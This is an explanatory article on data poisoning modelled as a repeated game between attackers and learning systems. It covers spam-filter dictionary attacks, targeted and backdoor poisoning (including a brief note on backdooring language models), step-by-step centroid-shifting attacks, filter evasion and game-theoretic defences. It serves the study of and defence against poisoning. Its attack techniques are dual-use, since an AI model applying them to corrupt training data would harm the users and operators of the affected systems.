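# Data Poisoning as a Repeated Game: How Learning Algorithms Can Anticipate an Adaptive Attacker

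## Data poisoning and the game between attacker and learner

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to make the resulting model fail or misbehave. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and many of these come from strangers, such as incoming mail, user ratings and web pages. Anyone who writes some of the examples can influence what the model learns. If the model's owner retrains it regularly, an attacker can see what the last batch of bad examples achieved and send a more effective one, and the owner can prepare for that next batch. Researchers study this contest with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

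### A spam filter and its weekly retraining

One of the first worked examples of data poisoning involved SpamBayes, a popular free email filter. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, considered an organisation that retrains the filter about once a week on all the mail its staff receive, including mail from spammers. The spammers can write anything in the body of a message, but the researchers assumed they had almost no control over the headers. They also have no control over the labels, because the organisation correctly labels their messages as spam.

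That turns out to be plenty. SpamBayes scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Suppose the training set holds S spam messages and H legitimate ones, and the word occurs in s of the first and h of the second. Before some smoothing, its score is

H × s / (H × s + S × h),

which runs from 0 (only ever in legitimate mail) to 1 (only ever in spam). Say "amortisation" occurs in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0. Now a spammer sends 101 messages, each containing an entire dictionary. The word occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages and its score jumps to about 0.91. Every other uncommon word in the dictionary goes the same way, and next week's honest mail looks like spam.

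Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on a filter trained on 10,000 messages. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, the filter performed so badly that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. A list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups did more damage than a standard English dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people actually use. As the researchers acknowledge, the 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the attack emails were enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained over six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

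A second, narrower attack tries to make the filter block a particular email. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid can send the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and staff names. With 300 such messages sent to a 5,000-message inbox, correctly guessing 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

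*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which groups of spammers tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Those attackers were tampering with the labels, which the spammers in the SpamBayes study could not do.

### What the attacker wants

The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates poisoning from evasion by timing. Poisoning happens while a model trains; evasion happens once the model is in use. A spammer who misspells a telltale word to slip past the filter is evading it, and the filter stays as it was. A spammer who sends dictionaries changes the filter itself. (In federated learning, where many devices send model updates to a server that combines them, an attacker can also send corrupted updates instead of corrupted data. That is model poisoning.)

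Poisoners have different aims. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy until it is useless, as the dictionary messages did. A targeted attack changes the answer on a few chosen inputs, such as the rival's bid. A backdoor attack teaches the model to misbehave only when a trigger appears. In the first example, from 2017, the attacker added a small patch to some training images, and the classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. In language models, as few as 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor.

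Targeted poisoning can also make a filter accept what it should block. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some days earlier, the spammer sends the harmless-looking "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that only counts words can't tell them apart. The attack works only if the organisation retrains on the harmless-looking message before the real campaign starts, so the attacker has to take the retraining schedule into account.

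### The causative game

Barreno and colleagues call attacks on training "causative", and they set them out as a game with two players, the learner and the attacker. It goes like this:

1. The learner chooses a training procedure, a rule that turns any dataset into a model.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures of their own. One shapes the training data. The other shapes the data that the finished model will face.
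3. The choices play out. The attacker's first procedure fixes the distribution from which the training set comes, and the learner's rule turns that set into a model. The attacker's second procedure, which may take both the training set and the model into account, then fixes the distribution of test cases. Each answer the model gives on those cases carries a cost, and the total is the result of the game.

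In the dictionary attack, the learner's procedure is the SpamBayes scoring rule. The attacker's first procedure adds 101 dictionaries to the training data, and the second does nothing, since the poisoned filter will misclassify ordinary mail. The learner's loss is the legitimate mail that goes missing. For simplicity, the authors mostly treat the learner's loss as the attacker's gain, which makes the game zero-sum. They also assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, following the usual security principle that it is safer to overestimate an opponent than to underestimate one.

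The learner chooses a learning rule before seeing any poisoned data, then uses it to fit a model after the attacker has acted. Some accounts put the attacker first because they count only the fitting as the learner's move. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes classical poisoning as a game in which the attacker commits to a poisoned dataset and the defender then fits the best model to it. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), which builds on the causative game, likewise has the victim train after the attacker has flipped some labels. Fitting a model to the data at hand leaves little room for strategy, so a learner who hopes to anticipate an attacker has to do so when choosing the rule.

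Barreno and colleagues discuss repetition in only a few lines. In their iterated version, the same game runs several times, each player tries to minimise total cost, and both can see everything that happened in earlier rounds. This changes which moves are good. A spammer may spend a week on messages that earn nothing, as in the watch example, and a learner may accept a slightly worse filter this week to do better the next.

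Full visibility is a generous assumption, and *StratFL* (2026) drops it in its model of a hidden attacker in federated learning. The server and the attacker each keep their decisions private and form beliefs about the other's decisions, and the attacker weighs the damage it can do against the risk of discovery.

### How much poison is too much

Past a certain share of the data, no training procedure can save the learner. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved this for a powerful attacker, one who knows the true rule the learner is after, can see the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. Each training example has a fixed chance of falling into the attacker's hands, and the attacker may replace it with anything. If the learner wants an error rate below e, the attacker can prevent it by controlling a share of at least

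e / (1 + e).

For e = 0.1, that is 0.1/1.1, or one example in eleven: about 9%.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same training data. Suppose e = 0.1 and there are two unusual kinds of email, A and B. In the first world A is spam and B is legitimate, and in the second it is the reverse. In each world, the kind that is spam makes up 10% of spam, the kind that is legitimate makes up 10% of legitimate mail, and the rest is ordinary mail that is clearly one or the other. In the first world, the attacker replaces one in eleven of the spam examples with a B, so the learner sees spam that is nine-elevenths ordinary, one-eleventh A and one-eleventh B. In the second world, the attacker inserts As instead, which produces the same mixture. The attacker corrupts the legitimate examples in the same way. The learner can't tell from the data which world it is in, so it has to guess, and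 a wrong guess misclassifies at least 10% of spam or of legitimate mail.

Neither more data nor a faster computer would help. An attacker who controls more than one-eleventh can behave honestly some of the time. The theorem needs only a mild condition, roughly that two of the rules the learner is choosing among disagree in both directions, as the two worlds do over A and B.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, state the limit the other way round, as the lowest error possible at a given poisoning rate ε, the share of examples the attacker controls. For a deterministic rule, this error is ε/(1 − ε), or 2ε if the attacker can look through the whole dataset and choose which examples to corrupt. Randomised rules can do somewhat better. At a poisoning rate of 1%, these formulas give errors of about 1% and 2%, whereas SpamBayes at the same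 rate was not worth using. Most of that damage therefore came from the training rule, and a better rule could in principle have avoided it. However, the general method that gets close to the limit searches every candidate rule by brute force, which is usually far too slow.

A low error rate is also little evidence that a targeted attack has failed. A filter can be right 99% of the time and still block every bid from one particular company.

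### The vocabulary of repeated play

A static attacker fixes all the poison before training starts, as when a spammer writes every dictionary message in advance. An adaptive attacker chooses the next poison after seeing the learner's past updates. A spammer could do this by checking each Monday which words the filter now treats as signs of spam. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give language models as a reason to study adaptive attackers, because developers keep updating these models on feedback from users they have no particular reason to trust.

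*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows that when a learner draws a single sample, an attacker who sees the clean data before acting has essentially no more power than one who doesn't, provided the learner can adjust its algorithm. In a repeated game, however, an adaptive attacker can also observe the model as it changes.

The stage game is one round of a repeated game. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) has a very small one, in which the defender decides whether to switch on protection, the attacker decides whether to attack, and each incurs a penalty for acting. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without protection and 20% of the time with it. Let the attacker's payoff be the chance of success, minus 0.3 if it attacks, and let the defender's loss be the chance of a successful attack,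 plus 0.1 if it switches on protection.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Here, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because constant protection keeps the attacker away and becomes wasted money, while the attacker will attack if there is never any protection. Both players therefore randomise. On average, the defender protects in five rounds out of six, the attacker attacks in one out of six, and the defender loses about 0.13 per round.

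In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. If the defender can credibly announce that it will protect slightly more than five rounds in six, the attacker no longer gains by attacking, so it stops, and the defender's loss falls to about 0.08. The defender protects about as often as before, and its gain comes entirely from the attacker knowing this in advance. A learner who publishes a training rule and sticks to it is in a similar position.

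In a basic repeated game, only the players' memory carries over from one round to the next. In retraining, the new model often starts from the old one, so the model carries over too. A Markov game represents this with a state, here the current model, that the players' moves change. For example, a spam filter might track average message length by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards the length of each new message. If the estimate is 100 words and a spammer sends a 1,000-word message, the estimate rises to 190, and the spammer's best next message depends on that new estimate. Bose and colleagues write such learners as an update rule that takes the current parameters and one new data point, which comes from the attacker with probability ε. They hold the rule fixed during the attack, so only the attacker makes moves and the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the one-player version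 of a Markov game. It becomes a two-player game again if the learner can also choose its rule during the attack.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) models data poisoning as a zero-sum game between an attacker and a learner over a series of learning tasks. It limits both how many tasks the attacker can poison and how much poison can go into each.

Discounting determines how much weight a player gives to future losses. A player with discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a loss t rounds away by δ to the power t. At δ = 0.9, a loss ten rounds away counts for about a third of the same loss today. Barreno and colleagues don't use discounting and add up the losses from all rounds equally.

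### Reacting and anticipating

Most security work has been reactive, with defenders responding to attacks that have already got through. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe a cycle in which the attacker studies the current system and finds a way around it, and the designer then collects the new attacks and retrains. For example, spammers write "che4p" for "cheap", the filter learns "che4p", and the spammers try something else. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, give a longer example. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images. Filters started to extract the text, so spammers added random noise to the images, and researchers then trained classifiers on the images' visual features.

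In the proactive alternative, the designer runs the cycle privately before deployment: identifying likely threats, simulating them, building countermeasures where they seem worthwhile, and then attacking the improved design. Biggio and colleagues say this can't cover aspects of the attacker that the designer doesn't know about or that later change, but it should slow the arms race by making each new attack take more time, skill and money to find.

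A learner that anticipates an attack can also make new mistakes when the attack doesn't come. Barreno and colleagues discuss an earlier spam classifier that assumed every spammer would disguise messages as effectively as possible. When spammers didn't disguise their messages, it misclassified some that the ordinary classifier had got right.

In a repeated game, a learner can do more to anticipate attacks than rehearse them before launch. A forward-looking learner chooses today's training rule by its effect on tomorrow's attack. It minimises this round's loss plus the discounted loss of future rounds, assuming that the attacker will respond to whatever rule it picks. For example, one of the defences Bursztein recommends is to cap the number of training examples that any one user can contribute. The cap discards honest reports along with dishonest ones, so the filter may be slightly worse in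 a quiet week. A learner that considers only this week's errors would then drop the cap, but a forward-looking learner would keep it if removing it would lead spammers to submit a flood of false reports next week.

Whether that is the right decision depends on how well the learner has predicted what the spammers would do. The learner can instead react to attacks without predicting them. According to Biggio and colleagues, a purely reactive defence can be competitive with a proactive one in certain abstract models if it keeps its regret low. Regret is how much more the defence loses than the best fixed choice in hindsight would have lost.

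## How an attacker plans across many training rounds

To predict an attacker's next move, a learner needs some idea of how the attacker plans. Each poisoned point changes the model that later points act on, so the attacker has to choose each point partly for what it makes possible in later rounds. Most of what researchers know about such plans comes from studying learners simple enough to analyse mathematically.

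### A filter that moves with its data

Take again the spam filter that tracks average message length. If θ is its current estimate and z is the length of a new message, the new estimate is

θ' = (1 − η)θ + ηz,

where η is the learning rate, here one tenth. Now add a defence: the filter ignores any message whose length differs from the current estimate by more than r. This is a simple form of trimming, which means discarding data points beyond a chosen distance. Measure length in hundreds of words, and suppose that every honest message has length μ = 1 and that r = 3. The filter then accepts anything up to 400 words.

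A spammer wants the filter to accept a 1,000-word message, but the limit is currently 400 words. The spammer first sends a 400-word message, which the filter accepts. This moves the estimate from 100 words to 130, so the limit rises to 430. The spammer sends 430 words next, then 460, and so on. These messages gain the spammer nothing except a higher limit, but if no other mail arrives, 20 of them raise the estimate to 700 and the 1,000-word message gets through.

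Honest mail pulls the estimate back. Suppose each new message comes from the spammer with probability ε, the poisoning rate, and the spammer always plays at the edge, sending a message of length θ + r. On average, one round changes the estimate by

η[εr − (1 − ε)(θ − μ)].

The spammer's push, εr, is the same wherever the estimate stands, while the pull of honest mail grows as the estimate moves away from μ. The two balance when the shift, θ − μ, reaches

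εr / (1 − ε).

For r = 3 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16. The estimate settles around 116 words, and the filter accepts messages of up to about 416. On average, the spammer can't push the estimate further by prolonging the attack. The learning rate η doesn't appear in the formula, so a smaller η slows the attack but doesn't change its end point.

At ε = 0.5 the shift reaches r, which puts honest messages at the edge of what the filter accepts. Beyond that point the filter rejects them, so their pull on the estimate disappears. Only the spammer's messages get in, and the estimate drifts away at a steady pace. If honest messages vary in length, the filter starts rejecting them sooner, and the short ones, which pull hardest, are the first to fall outside the limit.

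### How much a learner should remember

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed the same kind of learner as an intrusion detector. The detector represents each request to a web server as a point, keeps the average of past requests (the centroid), and raises an alarm at any request further than r from it. The attacker wants to send a specific malicious request that lies outside that radius, so it first sends acceptable requests to move the centroid towards that request. The attacker knows the algorithm and the centroid's current position, but can only add data, not alter existing data.

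In a single round, the attacker's best move is to add a point at the edge of the region the learner accepts, on the straight line towards the malicious request. Kloft and Laskov showed that repeating this move is also the best plan for the whole attack when the attacker supplies all the new data and the learner simply averages it. The attacker then has to keep going for many rounds but does not have to plan ahead.

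How fast it gets there depends on how the learner forgets. Suppose the learner starts from n clean points and averages over everything it has ever seen. Then i attack points can move the centroid by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. Each new point counts for less than the one before, so the price of a given shift rises exponentially, as Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006. With n = 1,000, a shift of one radius takes at least 1,700 points or so, and a shift of five radii takes about 147,000. However, a learner that never forgets also adjusts more and more slowly to honest changes in traffic. If it gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/n instead, the shift is i/n, and five radii cost only 5,000 points.

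Kloft and Laskov also tried a learner that discards the stored point nearest to each new arrival, which should keep the data varied. In simulations, the attacker still advanced at a steady rate, and it advanced faster than against the simpler rule when the data had many dimensions.

If the attacker supplies only a share ε of the traffic, the expected shift never exceeds ε/(1 − ε) radii, even with unlimited effort, so an attacker who needs a shift of D radii must control at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic. This bound is the result from the message-length example, with 1/n as the learning rate. Kearns and Li's limit on learning from corrupted data has the same form, because both depend on the ratio of poisoned to honest examples.

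The guarantee assumes that the learner accepts every honest point, which stops being true once the centroid has moved far enough. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a second version, in which the learner can reject honest points but watches its false-alarm rate. If more than a share α of honest requests set off the alarm, it returns to a safe earlier state. The limit on the expected shift becomes

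(ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α)).

With ε at 5% and α at 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The operator must accept some delay to get a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, before training on it.

The theory was tested on ten days of web traffic from a German research institute and on 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. An attacker with full control of the new data had to replace between 2% and 35% of a 250-point training set to get an exploit accepted. For an attacker who controlled only a share of the traffic, the formula predicted that the easiest exploit would need 5.5% of the traffic and the hardest 15.2%. In simulation, the easiest succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%, and the hardest succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. These thresholds are low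 because all the exploits lay within a fifth of a radius of the boundary. Even so, 5% of the traffic to a busy website is a lot for one attacker to generate.

### When to strike

An attacker who can alter only a few examples must also decide which ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this choice for classifiers that update after every example. The attacker may change at most K examples in a stream and is static, since it knows the whole stream beforehand, including its order.

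An attacker's aim depends on when the model is used. In the semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the final model, as when a company trains a classifier on a stream of data before deploying it. In the fully online setting, the attacker cares about the total damage across every model produced during training, as with a tool that predicts share prices while it learns.

In the message-length filter, the best time to attack depends on which of the two aims the attacker has. With a learning rate of 0.1, the last message has a weight of 10% in the final estimate, while a message from 20 rounds earlier has a weight of about 1.2%. An attacker who cares only about the final estimate should therefore wait until the end. If every round counts, the last message is a poor choice because it affects only one estimate, whereas an early message affects all the estimates that follow.

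Wang and Chaudhuri found much the same pattern on one synthetic dataset, two image datasets and one spam dataset. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the attacks that searched for the best positions placed their changes at the end of the stream in the semi-online setting. In the fully online setting, they mostly placed them at the start, although one spread its changes more widely on the image datasets. When the learning rate fell quickly, they placed them at the start in both settings, because later examples hardly moved the model.

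The best of these attacks did more damage than label flipping or an attack that ignored the order of the data. Semi-online learners were easier to damage than fully online ones, and learners whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suspected that in each case the model depended too heavily on a few examples. They recommended classifiers that average the models from many rounds, but did not test them.

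That seems to contradict the result for intrusion detection, where giving later points less weight made the attack exponentially harder. But a falling learning rate protects whatever the model learned first, so its effect depends on who supplies the early data. Kloft and Laskov's detector starts with n clean points and gives them full weight. Wang and Chaudhuri's classifier also starts from clean data, but its learning rate is highest at the start of the stream, when the attacker can already alter the data. A learner with a trusted starting set can benefit from lowering its learning rate, provided that the first untrusted data doesn't overwrite what it has learned.

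### Planning without seeing the future

Real attackers seldom know what data will arrive next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped that assumption and treated poisoning as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest cost. Their formulation has these parts:

- The state is the learner's current model, θ, together with the honest data point, z, that has just arrived.
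- The action is the point, a, that the attacker passes on to the learner in place of z. The learner then updates its model to f(θ, a), and the next honest point arrives at random.
- The running cost is λ times a measure of how far the model is from what the attacker wants, plus a charge for how much the attacker altered the point. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

The attacker tries to minimise the total running cost over all future rounds, discounted by a factor δ. It knows the learner's update rule and all the data so far, but not the distribution that the honest data come from. It therefore estimates that distribution from past data and uses the estimate to plan a series of actions against imagined future data. It carries out only the first action, then plans again when the next data point arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control and use it in cars and aircraft.

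Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on what this ignorance can cost. If h measures the gap between the estimated and true distributions, and G is the highest possible cost of one round, the attacker loses at most

δGh / (1 − δ)²

compared with one who knows the distribution. The gap shrinks as data accumulate, but the guarantee is weak for a patient attacker. At δ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, it comes to 9,900Gh. The total cost can't exceed 100G anyway, so the formula says nothing useful until h is down to about 0.01.

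Their experiments are better evidence that foresight matters little. In the first, a learning algorithm estimated the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1, while the attacker tried to push the estimates out to −3 and +3. The researchers compared the planner's total cost over 500 rounds with that of a clairvoyant attacker, who knew all the future data, and a greedy one, who minimised only the current round's cost.

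| Attacker | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planner | 1,265 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The planner altered the early points heavily, which counted against it in its objective, and then needed only small changes to hold the estimates in place. The greedy attacker never made those large early changes. On ten further tasks with real data, the planner matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven cases where it had enough computing time to look 80 rounds ahead, while greedy attacks did poorly on all ten. In several of the tasks, there were about 50 rounds in which the far-sighted attackers did worse on their objective than if they had done nothing, before their early changes began to help.

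A small calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker can lengthen every message that the length-tracking filter sees by an amount a. Each round, it gains 1 for every unit by which the estimate is too high and loses a²/2 for lengthening the messages. The greedy attacker considers only the next estimate, which its change raises by 0.1a, so it maximises 0.1a − a²/2 and picks a = 0.1. But one round's change adds 0.1a to the next estimate, 0.09a to the one after, and so on, for a total of a. A planner that doesn't discount future rounds therefore maximises a − a²/2 and picks a = 1. The estimate eventually settles too high by a, so the planner gains 0.5 per round and the greedy attacker 0.095.

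These attackers had an easier task than the spammer with 5% of the mail, because they could intercept and alter every data point, though with a penalty for doing so, and the learner had no filter. The results are better evidence of the value of planning than of how much damage a real attacker could do.

### Attack strength and sudden collapse

A greedy attacker can do far better if it gives the next round's gain the right weight. In the calculation above, multiplying that gain by ten, or 1/η, makes the attacker choose a = 1, as the planner does. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) built on the control formulation and gave its greedy attacker such a weight, tuned in advance by simulating the learner on past data. On two simple models, this attacker did almost as well as a clairvoyant one. For a small neural network, the clairvoyant plan was too hard to compute,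 but the greedy attacker still did better than one that never varied its attack and one trained by reinforcement learning. An attacker may therefore need much less computation than the earlier experiments suggested.

Margiotta and colleagues used a standard device from the theory of learning, in which a "teacher" supplies correct labels and a "student" learns from them. The attacker moves each label a fraction a of the way from the teacher's answer towards an answer of its own choosing. The student in the simplest case is a linear model that learns from large batches of examples, and it ends up the same fraction a of the way to the attacker's goal. Up to a constant factor, the attacker's long-run cost per round is

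(1 − a)² + Ca²,

where the first term is the remaining distance to its goal and C is the price of altering labels. The cost is lowest at a = 1/(1 + C). At C = 3, the student ends up a quarter of the way to the attacker's goal, and at C = 1 it ends up halfway.

As the attack gets stronger, the student moves gradually toward the attacker's goal, but its accuracy drops abruptly. Suppose the task is to sort examples into two classes and the attacker wants every answer reversed. Until the student is halfway to that goal, its scores are smaller than the teacher's but have the same sign, so it still classifies everything correctly. Past halfway, every sign flips and every answer is wrong. Lowering C from 1.1 to 0.9 moves the student only from 48% to 53% of the way, but takes it from no mistakes to getting everything wrong. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have no warning. With small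 batches, random variation makes the drop less abrupt.

Small batches also help the attacker. At C = 1, the greedy attacker moves the student 50% of the way with very large batches, 55% with batches of ten and 75% with one example at a time. This is because it must apply the same fraction a to every label in a batch, so it can tailor the fraction to an individual example only when the batch contains just one. If it can set the fraction separately for each label, it achieves 75% at any batch size. Larger batches therefore defend only against an attacker that must use the same fraction for the whole batch.

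An attacker who can poison only part of each batch does much worse. With large batches and a poisoning rate of ε, the penalty for altering labels effectively rises from C to C/ε. At C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the student moves only 9% of the way to the attacker's target. This calculation assumes the attacker doesn't know about the clean examples and so doesn't compensate for them.

Margiotta and colleagues then attacked undefended models that were learning to tell handwritten 1s from 7s or cats from dogs. The models ranged from logistic regression to two large image networks in which only the last layer was still learning. Accuracy collapsed beyond a critical attack strength in every model, even though the theory covers only linear ones.

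Other researchers studied how an attacker can plan against learners that gather their own data. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and observing the results, so poisoning it also changes what data it will collect next. Even a clairvoyant attacker could not read the future data, because it doesn't exist yet. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, limited how many rounds their attacker could poison, much as Wang and Chaudhuri had limited the number of altered examples. The attacker chose rounds in which a small change to the data would alter the learner's behaviour most.

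In all these studies, the learner follows a fixed rule and the attacker plans around it. Bose and colleagues later used the same control problem to compute certificates, which are proven upper limits on the damage, for learners that include the mean-tracker. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* lets the learner choose its own strategy, so the attacker has to plan against a learner that also plans ahead.

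## The single-round game between poisoner and filter

In the simplest stage game where both sides make choices, the learner picks a filter, the attacker picks the poison without seeing that choice, and the learner trains on the data that passes the filter.

### Why a fixed filter fails

The message-length filter accepts anything up to 400 words, so a spammer who knows the limit sends exactly 400. The learner would then prefer a limit of 399, which would block the spam but hardly any honest mail. But a spammer who expected a limit of 399 would have sent 399 words.

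Filters can therefore look better in tests than they are. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), common filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, since most attacks at the time were not designed to evade defences. The researchers then designed attacks that were, and by adding only 3% poisoned data they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% with the filters running. One method was to cluster the poisoned points in a few places so that they no longer looked like isolated outliers.

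*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) also points out that when the learner computes its filter from the incoming data, the attacker can use the poison in that data to move the filter. In the malware-detection experiments of *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), standard filters gave only limited protection against poisoned files that closely resembled normal ones.

### A game with no resting point

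Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a learner that doesn't reveal its filter in advance. The learner discards every point further than θ from the centre of the clean data. The attacker has N poisoned points and chooses how far from the centre to put each one. The game is zero-sum, and the learner's loss is

(harm from the poisoned points within θ) + Γ(θ),

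where Γ(θ) is the cost of throwing away genuine points. Poison does more harm further out, and a tighter filter throws away more genuine data.

The model assumes the poison doesn't move the centre. Ou and Samavi defend this for a learner that uses a robust estimate, such as the median, when the poison is a small share of the data. The assumption is safer for one round than for many, since Kloft and Laskov's attacker moved the centre step by step.

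Suppose the poison starts at the edge of the filter. The learner does better by tightening the filter slightly, which removes all the poison but also a few more genuine points. The attacker then moves the poison in to the new edge, and the learner tightens again. As the poison moves closer to the centre, it does less harm and the filter discards more genuine data, so eventually the learner does better to stop filtering. The attacker then moves the poison as far out as possible, and filtering becomes worthwhile again.

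Ou and Samavi call a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each player makes a single fixed choice, "very unlikely" in this game, because one player would almost always gain by changing its choice. Their proof rules out such an equilibrium except when the distance at which poison begins to do harm exactly equals the distance at which further tightening the filter stops benefiting the defender.

### Mixing several filters

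An equilibrium does exist if the learner picks its filter at random. In that equilibrium, the learner mixes at least two filters, and the attacker gains equally from placing poison at the edge of any of them. For every filter in the mix, the product

(harm of a point at this filter's edge) × (probability that the learner's filter is at least this loose)

is the same. If one edge were less attractive than the others, the attacker would avoid it, and the learner could loosen that filter and keep more genuine data at no risk.

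Ou and Samavi's algorithm uses this rule to approximate the best mix:

1. The learner estimates how much accuracy it loses by discarding a given share of the data, and how much harm a poisoned point does at each distance. It also guesses the number of poisoned points and decides how many filters to mix.
2. From a starting set of filters, it computes the probabilities that make the products equal.
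3. It works out its expected loss, assuming that all the poison lies just inside the tightest filter. Poison there always gets through, and by the equal-product rule the attacker can't do better elsewhere.
4. It adjusts the filters slightly to reduce this loss and returns to step 2, until the loss stops falling.

The experiment used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. The model was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin.

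| Share of data each filter removes | Probability of each filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | about a third each | 86.1% |

Both mixes did better than every fixed filter in the experiment, where the attacker knew the filter and put all the poison at its edge. Accuracy hardly changed with four or five filters.

The evidence is modest because it comes from one dataset and the half-point gap between the two mixes is about seven of the 1,381 test emails. The learner also had unusually good information, because Ou and Samavi took the harm and cost estimates from their own trials of fixed filters under attack.

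The two mixes are also hard to reconcile with each other. By the equal-product rule, the first implies that poison at the edge of the 15.7% filter does 51% as much harm as poison at the edge of the 5.8% filter. The second implies 50% at the 9.4% filter and 33% at the 16.3% filter. Harm would have to stay flat from 9.4% to 15.7% and then fall by a third between 15.7% and 16.3%, so at least one of the mixes is probably some way from equilibrium.

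A learner may not need to randomise if its defence has no sharp edge. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, have the server give a device's update less weight the more suspicious it looks. If a device poisons a share ρ of its data, its harmful influence is roughly proportional to

kρ − λρ²,

where k reflects how far the server trusts the device and λ is the severity of the penalty. The attacker does best at ρ = k/(2λ), and poisoning more would cost it more weight than it gained. At k = 1 and λ = 1, it poisons half the data.

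Wehbi and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their game has a pure equilibrium. In it, the server chooses the greatest severity λ allowed, because the payoff leaves out the harm of penalising honest devices. If the payoff included this harm as a term that rose smoothly and ever more steeply with λ, the server's choice would change, but a pure equilibrium would still exist.

### Whether to defend at all

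A learner may also have to decide whether to defend at all, as in the small game from *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*. Vehicles exchange safety messages containing data such as position and speed, and they jointly train a classifier to detect falsified ones. The attacker takes honest messages in the training data and overwrites their most informative features with extreme values typical of falsified messages, but keeps the "honest" label. The classifier then learns to accept falsified messages with those values. The defence searches the messages labelled honest for any that look falsified, relabels the most suspicious and discards some of the rest.

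The researchers measured how often attacks succeeded with and without this defence, but treated the costs of attacking and defending as free parameters. The numbers below are illustrative. The success rates are the same as in the earlier example, 80% without the defence and 20% with it, but the cost of attacking rises to 0.4 and the cost of defending to 0.3.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
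| **Defend** | learner loses 0.5, attacker loses 0.2 | learner loses 0.3, attacker gets 0 |
| **Don't defend** | learner loses 0.8, attacker gains 0.4 | both get 0 |

Both players still randomise in equilibrium, each at the rate that leaves the other with no reason to prefer either option:

- The learner defends with probability (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 2/3.
- The attacker attacks with probability 0.3 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 1/2.

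On average, the learner loses 0.4 per round and the attacker gains nothing. Each player's probability of acting depends on the other player's cost. If the cost of defending fell to 0.1, the learner would still defend two-thirds of the time, but the attacker would attack in only one round out of six.

With other costs, the game can have a pure equilibrium. At the same success rates, there are four regions:

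| Cost of attacking | Cost of defending | Equilibrium | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | any | no attack, no defence | 0 |
| below 0.8 | above 0.6 | always attack, never defend | 0.8 |
| below 0.2 | below 0.6 | always attack, always defend | 0.2 + cost of defending |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | below 0.6 | both randomise | 4/3 × cost of defending |

A more effective defence can't by itself bring about the first outcome, because its boundary depends only on how often an undefended attack succeeds. If the defence stopped every attack, the players would randomise in what had been the third region. To deter attacks altogether at moderate costs, the learner has to move first.

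### The value of commitment

As before, the learner can deter the attack by publicly committing to defend slightly more often than in equilibrium. If it defends 68% of the time, an attack succeeds with probability 0.392, so the attacker's expected gain is just below the attack's cost of 0.4. The learner then loses only what the defence itself costs, about 0.20 per round, half its equilibrium loss.

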